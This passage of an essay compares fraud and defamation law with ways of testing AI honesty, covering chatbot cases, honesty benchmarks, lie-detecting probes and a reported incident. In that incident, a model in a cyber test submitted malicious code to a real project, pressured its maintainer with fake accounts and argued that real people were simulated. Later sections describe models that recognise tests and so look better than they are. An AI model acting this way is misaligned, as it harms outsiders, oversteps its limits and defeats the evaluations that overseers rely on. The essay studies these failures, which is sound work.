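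Rivers did not need to ask what anyone at Air Canada believed, because negligence doesn't depend on belief. He also had no evidence of how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. Air Canada did not explain what kind of system it was, so it may not have been a language model. Rivers inferred carelessness because the chatbot contradicted the web page and the airline had failed to explain the contradiction.

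The law professor Steve Hedley, in an email to other academics, called *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The inference was still reasonable, because Air Canada had written the policy and could easily have compared the chatbot's answers with it.

The employee who admitted the mistake by email in February 2023 also said that the airline had noted it so that it could update the chatbot. If the airline had left the chatbot unchanged and it had misled another passenger a month later, that passenger could have used the email as evidence of fraud, because the company would have known about the specific false answer. A court could then have asked who decided to leave it in place.

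### The invented embezzlement: *Walters v OpenAI*

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could not have checked a falsehood so easily. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington's attorney general. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not open links. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl found this out within an hour and a half, but Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation.

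A Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the court gave three reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because he had received output stating that ChatGPT could not read the document and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had admitted that he suffered no harm. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) describes these grounds as independent, so any one of them would have been enough to defeat the claim.

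Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the system would produce false statements. The court answered that this standard would impose strict liability, making OpenAI pay for every error however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of the precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken. OpenAI's expert gave unrebutted testimony that the company led the industry in reducing errors.

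Neither Moffatt nor Walters had evidence of how the company had tested its chatbot. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held the lack of evidence against Air Canada, while the court in *Walters* held it against the claimant. The difference makes some sense, because Air Canada had to check its chatbot against a policy it had written itself, whereas OpenAI would have had to check claims about anyone a user might mention.

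In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman thinks the case was too weak to show much about liability. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards, since a company its size more or less sets them.

### How fault in defamation differs from fault in fraud

Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, while fraud law protects the person who relied on it. A private individual suing for defamation in Georgia has to prove negligence, which is not enough for fraud. Public figures in the United States must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The court held that Walters was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights, so even if OpenAI had been careless, he would still have needed to prove actual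 malice.

Actual malice resembles scienter, but it covers fewer speakers. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court required evidence that the publisher had serious doubts about the statement. A speaker who neither knows nor cares whether his statement is true may never have thought about it enough to doubt it. He can still be liable for fraud under *Derry*, because he has no honest belief in it. Nobody at OpenAI had thought about Walters's finances. That makes actual malice almost impossible to prove for a typical chatbot error, but it leaves some room to argue about fraud.

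The Georgia court also treated OpenAI's general efforts to reduce errors as proof that it did not act with actual malice. Goldman reads the decision as implying that such efforts always rule out actual malice. That rule would be too broad, because a company can spend heavily on accuracy and still ignore written notice that its chatbot is accusing a particular man of embezzlement.

English defamation law usually doesn't require a commercial publisher to be at fault, although the claimant must show serious harm to reputation. Liability therefore depends largely on who counts as the publisher. According to Enyo Law, the UKJT's drafters think that anyone who reviews AI output before publication is liable as an editor. Whittaker reports that a company that publishes AI output in the course of business will most likely be liable even if no human has checked it, and will then lose several common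 defences.

### The rulings of 2026

On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over statements that Google's AI tools had generated about him. The decision lets the case continue but does not establish that Google was at fault.

One of Starbuck's arguments for actual malice uses the AI's own output as evidence against Google. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls this a "sensational" theory, in which a chatbot's output allegedly exposes its maker's wrongdoing. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge was not yet willing to reject the idea that Google's AI can understand its own programming.

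If a Google engineer testified that managers knew about the false statements, a court could ask how he found out. A chatbot's account of its maker's motives comes from the same system that allegedly invented facts about Starbuck, and the answer doesn't show whether the account has a better source. It might be a useful lead if it pointed to a document that Starbuck's lawyers could demand. On its own, it is much weaker evidence of what Google knew than a complaint that reached the company and went unanswered.

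A Munich court avoided the question of knowledge when it ordered Google on 28 May 2026 to stop repeating false claims from AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above search results. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google's system had confused two publishing companies with disreputable firms and linked them to scams.

German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant, which becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains why the court applied the stricter standard of direct liability to Google. An AI Overview combines its sources into a new text, and this one contained assertions that appeared in none of them. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so the court treated the text as Google's own. It rejected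 the argument that users should have checked the summary against the links. It also saw no need to give AI Overviews the special protection that search engines have, because people can navigate the internet with links alone.

According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court was also concerned that people harmed by invented claims would otherwise have no legal remedy, since there is no one else to sue if no website made the claim.

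The result fits the pattern in which lawmakers give a narrower remedy when they don't require a guilty mind. The publishers won a preliminary injunction that requires Google to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but they did not win damages for the claims already made. Google was planning to appeal in June. Vetrugno lists similar rulings from Hamburg, where a chatbot had made up a claim, and from Hamm, where the judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

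### Four proposals and the refund chatbot

Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should look for anything like intent in an AI system. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *Law of Risky Agents*, think it should not, because these systems have no intentions. They point out that the law already deals with entities, such as corporations, that lack a single human intention. It either ascribes an intention to them, for example by presuming that people intend the consequences of their actions, or holds them to a standard of behaviour regardless of intent. Ayres and Balkin would apply these objective standards to the people and companies behind AI.

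A standard of behaviour works well for the café owner. A court would ask whether the shop had taken reasonable steps to keep its chatbot accurate, and could reach the same result as in *Moffatt*. Presuming intent would be riskier in a fraud case, because any shop can foresee that its chatbot will sometimes be wrong. A court that presumed the shop intended those errors would treat ordinary mistakes as lies.

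Daniel Gervais and John Nay (2026) treat legal intent as functional and attributable. On a view like this, a court can look at what the system's behaviour achieves and assign the intent to a person or company, without finding a conscious purpose inside the system. One false answer about refunds would show very little about intent. In an invented example, investigators run 1,000 test conversations. The chatbot promises a 90-day refund period in 300 of the 500 where the customer is still deciding whether to buy, but in only 5 of the 500 where the customer already wants her money back. It is giving the false answer mainly when that helps to make a sale. Random error would be very unlikely to produce that difference, and an old policy document in the chatbot's files would not explain it either.

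That is good evidence about the chatbot, and investigators could rarely get such evidence about a human salesman, because they can't put him through the same conversation 1,000 times. Deciding who should answer for the pattern is harder. The developer may have trained the model to increase sales without telling the shop, or the shop may have written instructions that accidentally caused the pattern. If the court attributes the intent to the shop anyway, it may find a company guilty of fraud when nobody there knew of the deception. The Bank of New England made this objection to adding up what its employees knew. The objection matters less if the shop only has to refund £400 than if it faces punitive damages or a prosecution.

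In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for people) without treating them as full legal persons. Developers would design the agents to refuse illegal instructions. The proposal mainly concerns high-stakes uses, such as government. O'Keefe and his colleagues recognise that many laws depend on mental states, and that lawyers would still have to work out how to apply those requirements to AI agents.

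The refund chatbot shows why this is difficult. If the shop had given it an out-of-date policy with a 90-day period, its answer would be like an honest mistake. If its instructions contained the 30-day policy, the answer would look more like a lie, much as a surveyor's report in the seller's files counts against the seller. But a system can overlook or misread its instructions, so the court would still have to infer whether the false answer was a mistake, as it does with people. Even if the chatbot had breached a duty, it would have no money to pay the café owner, and the law would need another rule to decide who should. The proposal would help more if the manager had told the chatbot to promise 90 days, because a chatbot designed to follow the law would refuse and the café owner would never receive the false answer.

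Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, defends negligence as a basis for liability. Under a negligence rule, the shop would probably lose, because it could have asked the chatbot 100 sample questions and compared the answers with its own policy. The developer would probably win if it had sold a general-purpose model and had no way of knowing that policy. The UKJT similarly expects careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications to be liable more often than companies that make general-purpose models.

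A negligence claim avoids the question of what the chatbot knew, but the claimant has to prove what a careful company would have done, and Walters could not. A claimant seeking £400 would not pay an expert in software testing to prove it. Courts could make such small claims practical by inferring carelessness from an unexplained error, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*, or by making the company prove that it took care. Some AI researchers would apply a similar test to the output, asking whether the system should have recognised that its statement was unacceptably likely to be false.

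Of these four approaches, negligence and the objective standards of Ayres and Balkin give the café owner the most realistic claim, and neither requires a theory of machine minds. The functional approach is more useful when someone alleges that a chatbot systematically misled customers, because the pattern may be evidence of a purpose that was never written down in an email.

### What companies say about their own systems

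American regulators opened investigations in 2026 that may not require anyone to decide what a chatbot knew. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and to OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it obtain an order against a misleading claim without proving that anyone lied. The FTC has not found that either company broke the law.

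Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes two kinds of allegation. One is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The other is that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

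The first allegation concerns the company's own statements, so ordinary fraud law could apply to them if the states wanted to prove scienter. People wrote and approved those statements, and the states can ask what test results and complaints those people had seen. The second allegation concerns the chatbot's outputs, which nobody at OpenAI approved individually. Those outputs can be evidence that the company's assurances were false. To show that the company knew the assurances were false, the states would need evidence that reports of the outputs had reached the people who gave the assurances, or that those people had avoided reading the reports.

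The café owner's case can divide in the same way. Suppose the shop advertises its chatbot as "always accurate on refunds" after finding in its own tests that a third of the answers were wrong. The manager who approved the advertisement knew it was false, even though she never saw the answer about 90 days. If the café owner trusted the chatbot because of the advertisement, she can sue for deceit over the manager's statement, and the court doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot can lie.

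## Setting honesty standards for AI systems from their outputs

An investigator can test whether the refund chatbot's promise of 90 days is true by comparing it with the shop's written policy. She can also run many test conversations to see whether the false answer appears mainly when it helps a sale, which provides circumstantial evidence of what the system believes.

In law, the first kind of test corresponds to truth-based and reasonable-care standards, and the second to fraud. A high error rate doesn't show that a system is dishonest, just as the wrong figure for the barges in *Howard Marine* didn't show that O'Loughlin was lying.

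### Negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, argued that rules for AI should begin with the truth of statements. They were writing when GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was among the most capable systems. They defined three properties of an AI system:

- It is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes it.
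- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes something, that thing is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it believes everything it states and everything it believes is true. An honest system with some false beliefs can still state falsehoods. In theory, a truthful system could be dishonest, like the executive in *Omnicare* who thinks she is lying about her televisions but is right. Evans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for a fully truthful system, which would have to disbelieve some of its statements and still be right every time.

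No system can avoid every falsehood, so they relaxed the standard in two ways. Judges don't always know what is true, so the standard covers statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable risk depends on the context and on the wording. A statement that is more than 50 per cent likely to be true can still fail if it implies much more confidence than that. The system can't always know what is true either, so it breaches the standard only if it could feasibly have recognised the risk. Evans and colleagues called such a statement a negligent falsehood, and said that judges should consider:

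1. what information the system had
2. how well contemporary AI can understand the topic
3. what standard of evidence applies, which may differ between subjects.

The system's reason for making the statement is irrelevant. A current system can easily read a refund policy, so if the shop's chatbot had the 30-day policy in its instructions and said 90 days, its answer was a negligent falsehood, whether it misread the policy or was trying to sell a grinder.

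If the shop had supplied an old policy with a 90-day period, the chatbot could not have known that the period was wrong. Evans and colleagues would hold developers or the people instructing a system responsible for negligent falsehoods, but would probably sanction nobody if another source had misled the system. Here the shop both instructed the chatbot and misled it. This case is easier under ordinary negligence law, because a court can ask whether the shop was careless with its policy documents.

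The two kinds of negligence also apply to different things. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would look mainly at how people designed, tested and deployed a chatbot, whereas *Truthful AI* looks at the statement and what the system could have recognised. A company could take every reasonable precaution and its system could still produce a negligent falsehood in the second sense. If the company had to pay for that falsehood, it would in effect be strictly liable, even though the standard uses the word "negligent".

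The standard also rises as AI improves, so an error that was excusable in 2021 might be negligent in 2026. That gives developers a reason to keep up with one another. But Goldman's objection to judging OpenAI by industry practice applies here too, since a few large companies mostly determine what current AI can do.

### The case against testing only for honesty

Evans and colleagues gave several reasons for not relying on honesty alone. It was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 had beliefs. Even if later systems had them, a developer who wanted a system that could lie might build one whose beliefs nobody could read.

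A product may also combine several AI systems without clear boundaries between them. This has been compared to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know is false. Nobody has said anything they disbelieve, so nobody has breached an honesty standard. The case of the press officer and the returns clerk raises the same problem. A truthfulness standard avoids it because it applies to the product as a whole.

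Evans and colleagues warn that an honesty check can reward a system for adopting false beliefs, which they call "strategic delusion". Suppose a developer trains a sales chatbot to close sales and penalises it for saying anything it believes is false. Saying that the period is 90 days sells grinders, but the chatbot believes it is 30 days. It can avoid the penalty by telling the truth and losing sales, or by coming to believe that the period is 90 days and keeping the sales. A developer could encourage strategic delusion on purpose, perhaps by changing a system's beliefs only when the new beliefs would mislead a customer.

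Under *Derry v Peek*, a director who has talked himself into believing a prospectus has a defence. But a director can't usually choose a belief because it benefits him. Training repeatedly changes an AI system in whatever direction increases its reward, so the same defence could be a much larger loophole for AI.

*Truthful AI* also uses "lie" differently from lawyers. It defines an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. Under this definition, a chatbot lies when it states profitable falsehoods that training has pushed it towards, even if it believes them or has no beliefs. A court applying *Derry* would not find that the chatbot had committed fraud.

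The main drawback of a truthfulness standard is that somebody has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues worried that governments or other political interests might use that power for censorship and propaganda, so they wanted to target egregious falsehoods and leave room for unconventional views. They also thought honesty certification could be a useful part of a wider standard.

They proposed benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and bodies to certify AI systems and judge disputed statements. Researchers and companies have since built many benchmarks. Ordinary courts and tribunals have handled disputes over individual statements, as in *Moffatt* and the Munich case about AI Overviews.

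### How often models guess

A system can satisfy a truthfulness standard by saying nothing, as Evans and colleagues noted, so a useful test must also reward correct answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. The firm's overall index of model performance weights accuracy on these questions at 10 per cent and avoiding wrong guesses at 5 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

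The firm measures guessing with a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

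Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the model with a rate of 59 per cent answers 236 wrongly and declines 164, while the model with a rate of 4 per cent answers 16 wrongly and declines 384. The first gives its users almost 15 times as many wrong answers for the same number of correct ones.

A marker only has to compare the answers with the facts, so the measure does not require knowing what the model believes. It comes close to measuring the overstated confidence that counts as fraud under section 526 of the Restatement. But the hallucination rate does not show how sure the model was. Some of the 236 wrong answers might be mistakes repeated so often in the training data that the model would give them with complete confidence.

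A single run of the test would score a false belief and a guess stated as fact the same, but an investigator could separate them by asking each question 20 times. If a model names the same wrong inventor every time, it probably has a settled false belief. If it names nine different inventors and states each one as fact, it has no settled answer, and its assertions overstate what it knows.

The word "hallucination" can mislead here because it suggests a mental event. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, warned lawyers that computer scientists use such words as technical terms, without meaning that a model works the way a person does. Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers without determining whether the model "knew" that it was guessing.

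### Asking for the belief separately

To test a model's honesty, researchers need evidence of its beliefs other than the disputed statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets this evidence from neutral questions. In each of more than 1,000 scenarios, one prompt pressures the model to say something false, for example by giving it the job of protecting a client's reputation, and other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers do not assume that the model has a belief to contradict.

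The study separately compared the neutral answers with the truth, so a model could be honest but wrong, or well informed but dishonest. Larger models tended to have more accurate beliefs, but they were not more honest. A truthfulness benchmark that put no pressure on the models would have shown only the improvement in accuracy.

The neutral answer serves the same purpose as Curtler's message that the rate was "looking like 29", which gave the court evidence of his estimate from outside the submission. But Curtler was writing to a colleague in the course of his work, while a neutral prompt is another question from a tester, so the answer is good evidence of the model's belief only if the model has no reason to slant it too. The pressured answer can also be ambiguous, because a model told to act as a publicist may be playing a part, and a reader who knows this might not take its words as a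 sincere claim.

### Detecting lies from internal activity

Researchers can also look inside a model. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a simple program, called a probe, to recognise deception from the numbers a language model computes while it answers. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests.

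Those results are much better than people achieve by watching a witness, but a probe's findings, like a court's, become less reliable when lies are rarer. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 answers are deceptive (an invented figure). A probe that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten will be correct.

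Probes may also fail on kinds of lie that they were not trained to recognise. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. Its seven datasets cover different reasons for lying and different subjects, including the world and the model itself. The researchers tested three detection methods, some using only the text and others using the model's internal activity. All three consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially when nobody could tell from the transcript alone that the model was lying, which is when an investigator would most want a detector.

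Lie detectors for AI are also hard to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If a researcher tells a model to lie, she knows that the answer is a lie, but the model's internal activity might reflect that it is following an instruction. If the model makes a false statement without being told to, she must first work out whether it believed the statement, which is what she wanted to use the detector to find out. Vilares and Jones avoided this problem in their brain-scanning experiment by controlling whether each participant knew about the contraband. An AI researcher can control what a prompt contains, but not everything that a model learned in training.

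In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was similarly cautious about tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools are becoming the basis of Anthropic's monitors for its deployed systems, but his team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator could use such a monitor to decide which conversations to examine, and then look for other evidence.

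### Replaying a model's misconduct

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had to investigate what a model knew after a test went wrong in July 2026. AISI had asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. It deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

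In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm. The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas" belonging to the exercise, but they were real people who had nothing to do with it.

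A lawyer would want to know whether the model believed its own description. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by replaying the incident with different information. During a long task, a model's software periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly suggested that the people were simulated. They also added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet.

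The researchers let the model continue its task from each edited summary, while another AI system invented realistic results so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they stopped the task and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it kept attacking. With all 16 additions, it continued in every run. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

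The replays are like sending the seller back to the day of the sale with the surveyor's report to see whether he still quotes the wrong figure. The summary's contents rarely mattered, so ignorance explains the original attack much less well than it would have if better information had stopped Mythos 5. The model behaved like Lord Herschell's speaker who does not care whether his statement is true.

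That still doesn't show what the model believed in July, when its summary contained none of the added facts. Similarly, a seller who would have lied even if he had the surveyor's report may never have received it, and may have believed his figure.

### Bad reasons for a convenient belief

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when it answered that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers, the model relied on a project file containing instructions for Claude, which it took to be bait for an attack, though human programmers who use Claude commonly have such a file. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must control the maintainer. This argument assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise, which was the point in dispute.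 In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was 2026.

All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers concluded that it was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which the usefulness of a conclusion influences whether the model reaches it. They suspect that training favoured this because it helped models complete tasks.

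Their explanation closely resembles the strategic delusion that *Truthful AI* described five years earlier. The evidence for the cause is indirect, since AISI had little information about the training. Anthropic investigated the training after separate incidents and could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but found such reasoning less common in its later models.

Motivated reasoning makes it harder to check a model's honesty by reading its reasoning. After one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the bad reasoning made the actions look justified. A company director who writes an insincere memo to protect himself knows that it is insincere, but a model whose written reasoning reflects a bias may have no contradictory thought for a monitor to find.

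### What the replays could not settle

The evidence fits several accounts of the model's state of mind. Mythos 5 might have recognised that the maintainer was real and attacked anyway. It might have sincerely held an unreasonable belief, which would give a person a defence to deceit. Or it might not have considered the question while working. Across the models tested, 11 to 57 per cent of runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

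The correct answers do not rule out the last account, because a direct question draws attention to the maintainer. Mythos 5 could answer correctly when asked but not use the same information during a long task. Lord Bramwell similarly thought the directors in *Derry* might have known a fact without having it in mind. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may work better for direct questions than for long tasks, but they could not test this.

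The model's behaviour doesn't quite fit wilful blindness either. Its answers are some evidence that it thought the maintainer was probably real, but *Global-Tech* also requires deliberate steps to avoid finding out. The model instead argued badly from evidence it already had.

The size of the gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models they compared answered yes and still attacked frequently. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The judges in the LIBOR cases also reached different results because they read the bank's question differently. A belief test needs a question that matches the disputed belief, and a tester who tries only one wording may not notice that the result depends on the wording.

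Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence about the model's thinking came from its own answers and written reasoning, with no clear way to verify either. They also studied only cybersecurity exercises, in which a model can reasonably expect some things to be simulated.

### Two models with the same error rate

Changing the facts is one way to learn from reruns. A tester can also change what a model gains by a false answer. Suppose two sales models each answer the same 1,000 questions about products, and their instructions promise a point for every sale. Each gives 80 false answers. The tester then removes the points and asks the same questions again. Model A still gives 80 false answers, but Model B gives only 10. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

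Chance would almost never produce such a large drop. A's false answers seem to come from missing or mistaken information, while about 70 of B's depended on the reward. A test of truth alone would have scored the models equally in the first run. The comparison uses the idea behind *Truthful AI*'s definition of a lie, because B's statements change with what benefits B while the facts stay the same.

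The tester should then look at what replaced the 70 falsehoods. Suppose 50 became correct answers and 20 became "I don't know." B could evidently produce the right answer in the 50 cases. In the other 20 it seems to have been guessing, so its original answers there were closer to overstated confidence than to a plain lie.

Even the 50 corrected answers do not prove that B disbelieved what it said, because the reward might have biased its reasoning as well as its statements. The tester could restore the points and ask B for its best estimate where the answer can't affect a sale. If B then gives the right answer, it resembles the pharmacy manager who reported a price he did not believe. If it repeats the falsehood, it may have come to believe the answer that earned points. A belief-based standard would count B's false statement as dishonest only in the first case, but under the standard in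 *Truthful AI* it could be a negligent falsehood in both, since B had what it needed to answer correctly.

### Models that recognise a test

Now add a Model C, which behaves exactly like B in ordinary use but recognises 90 per cent of test questions. When it recognises one, it ignores the reward and answers as B does without it. In the first run, with the points available, C should give about

0.9 × (10 false answers) + 0.1 × (80 false answers) = 17 false answers.

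In the second run it gives 10. C looks far more truthful than A and far less sensitive to rewards than B. A buyer who relied on these results would choose C, which would then give real customers 80 false answers in every 1,000, most of them to make a sale. A model could also defeat the comparison by giving the same 80 false answers in the second run, so that it appeared merely ignorant, like A.

This problem already affects real tests. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table gives some of the results.

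| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent |
| Opus 5 | 1 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 per cent |

The later Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

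A model that suspects a situation is simulated can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might have acted more carefully if it had thought real people were involved. AISI still recommends treating misconduct in such runs as important evidence, partly because models have also wrongly concluded that real situations were simulated. The malicious code was outside the task's limits whether or not the results were real.

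Testers cannot solve the problem by discarding runs in which a model mentions a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used tools to examine the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and that these tools indicated the model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts without writing this in its reasoning. The tools may be wrong, for the same reasons a lie detector may be. But if the figure is even roughly right, a transcript with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model thought the situation was real.

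### Where the legal comparison breaks down

AI testers can estimate what share of a particular model's false statements are lies by running thousands of conversations with and without a reward. Courts almost never have such an estimate to start from.

She has more difficulty interpreting what she finds. Judges draw on their experience of people, so they have some idea of what a director might do for money. That experience is less helpful with Mythos 5, since nobody paid it to attack the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably driven to complete its task, but they say this is difficult to analyse.

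Familiar signs of guilt can therefore mislead. A person who opens fake accounts to pressure a stranger almost certainly knows that the stranger is real, but a model that thinks it is in a simulated exercise might open the same accounts as part of the exercise. The sign has a much lower likelihood ratio for the model, and testers do not yet have enough experience with models to estimate how much lower.

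Legal penalties also work partly because people fear them. A model has no money or professional reputation to lose, and a court can't assume that penalising one model will make another behave better. The penalty has to fall on a developer or user, who can then change the system. Retraining may work better than deterrence, and Anthropic suggests that new training environments help to explain the decline in biased reasoning. But if a developer trains a model to pass a particular honesty test, passing becomes weaker evidence of honesty, because the model may have learned to recognise the test or to believe whatever answers pass it. Courts don't face the second problem with an executive, who can destroy documents after learning how courts infer knowledge but can't have his beliefs retrained.

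These difficulties make truth-based standards attractive, but such standards work only if someone can check the answer. Anyone can compare a refund period with a written policy. Evans and colleagues imagined a hunter-gatherer trying to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs, and thought that people might one day be in that position with advanced AI. They propose judging how likely a statement is to be false, which helps when the evidence is incomplete but helps less when the system is better than its judges at assessing the evidence, because they might penalise it for a surprising truth. They also suggested that other AI systems could assist the judges, but the judges would then need a reason to trust those systems.

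A claim about the speaker's own intentions or opinions, as in *Edgington* and *Hayes*, cannot be judged true or false without asking what the speaker intended or believed. So if a model states that it means to stay within the limits of an exercise, or that it does not think it is being tested, a truth-based standard requires the same inquiry as a belief-based one. An investigator can check a model's claim that it read the rules against a record of the files it opened, but that record will not show whether the model meant to follow them.
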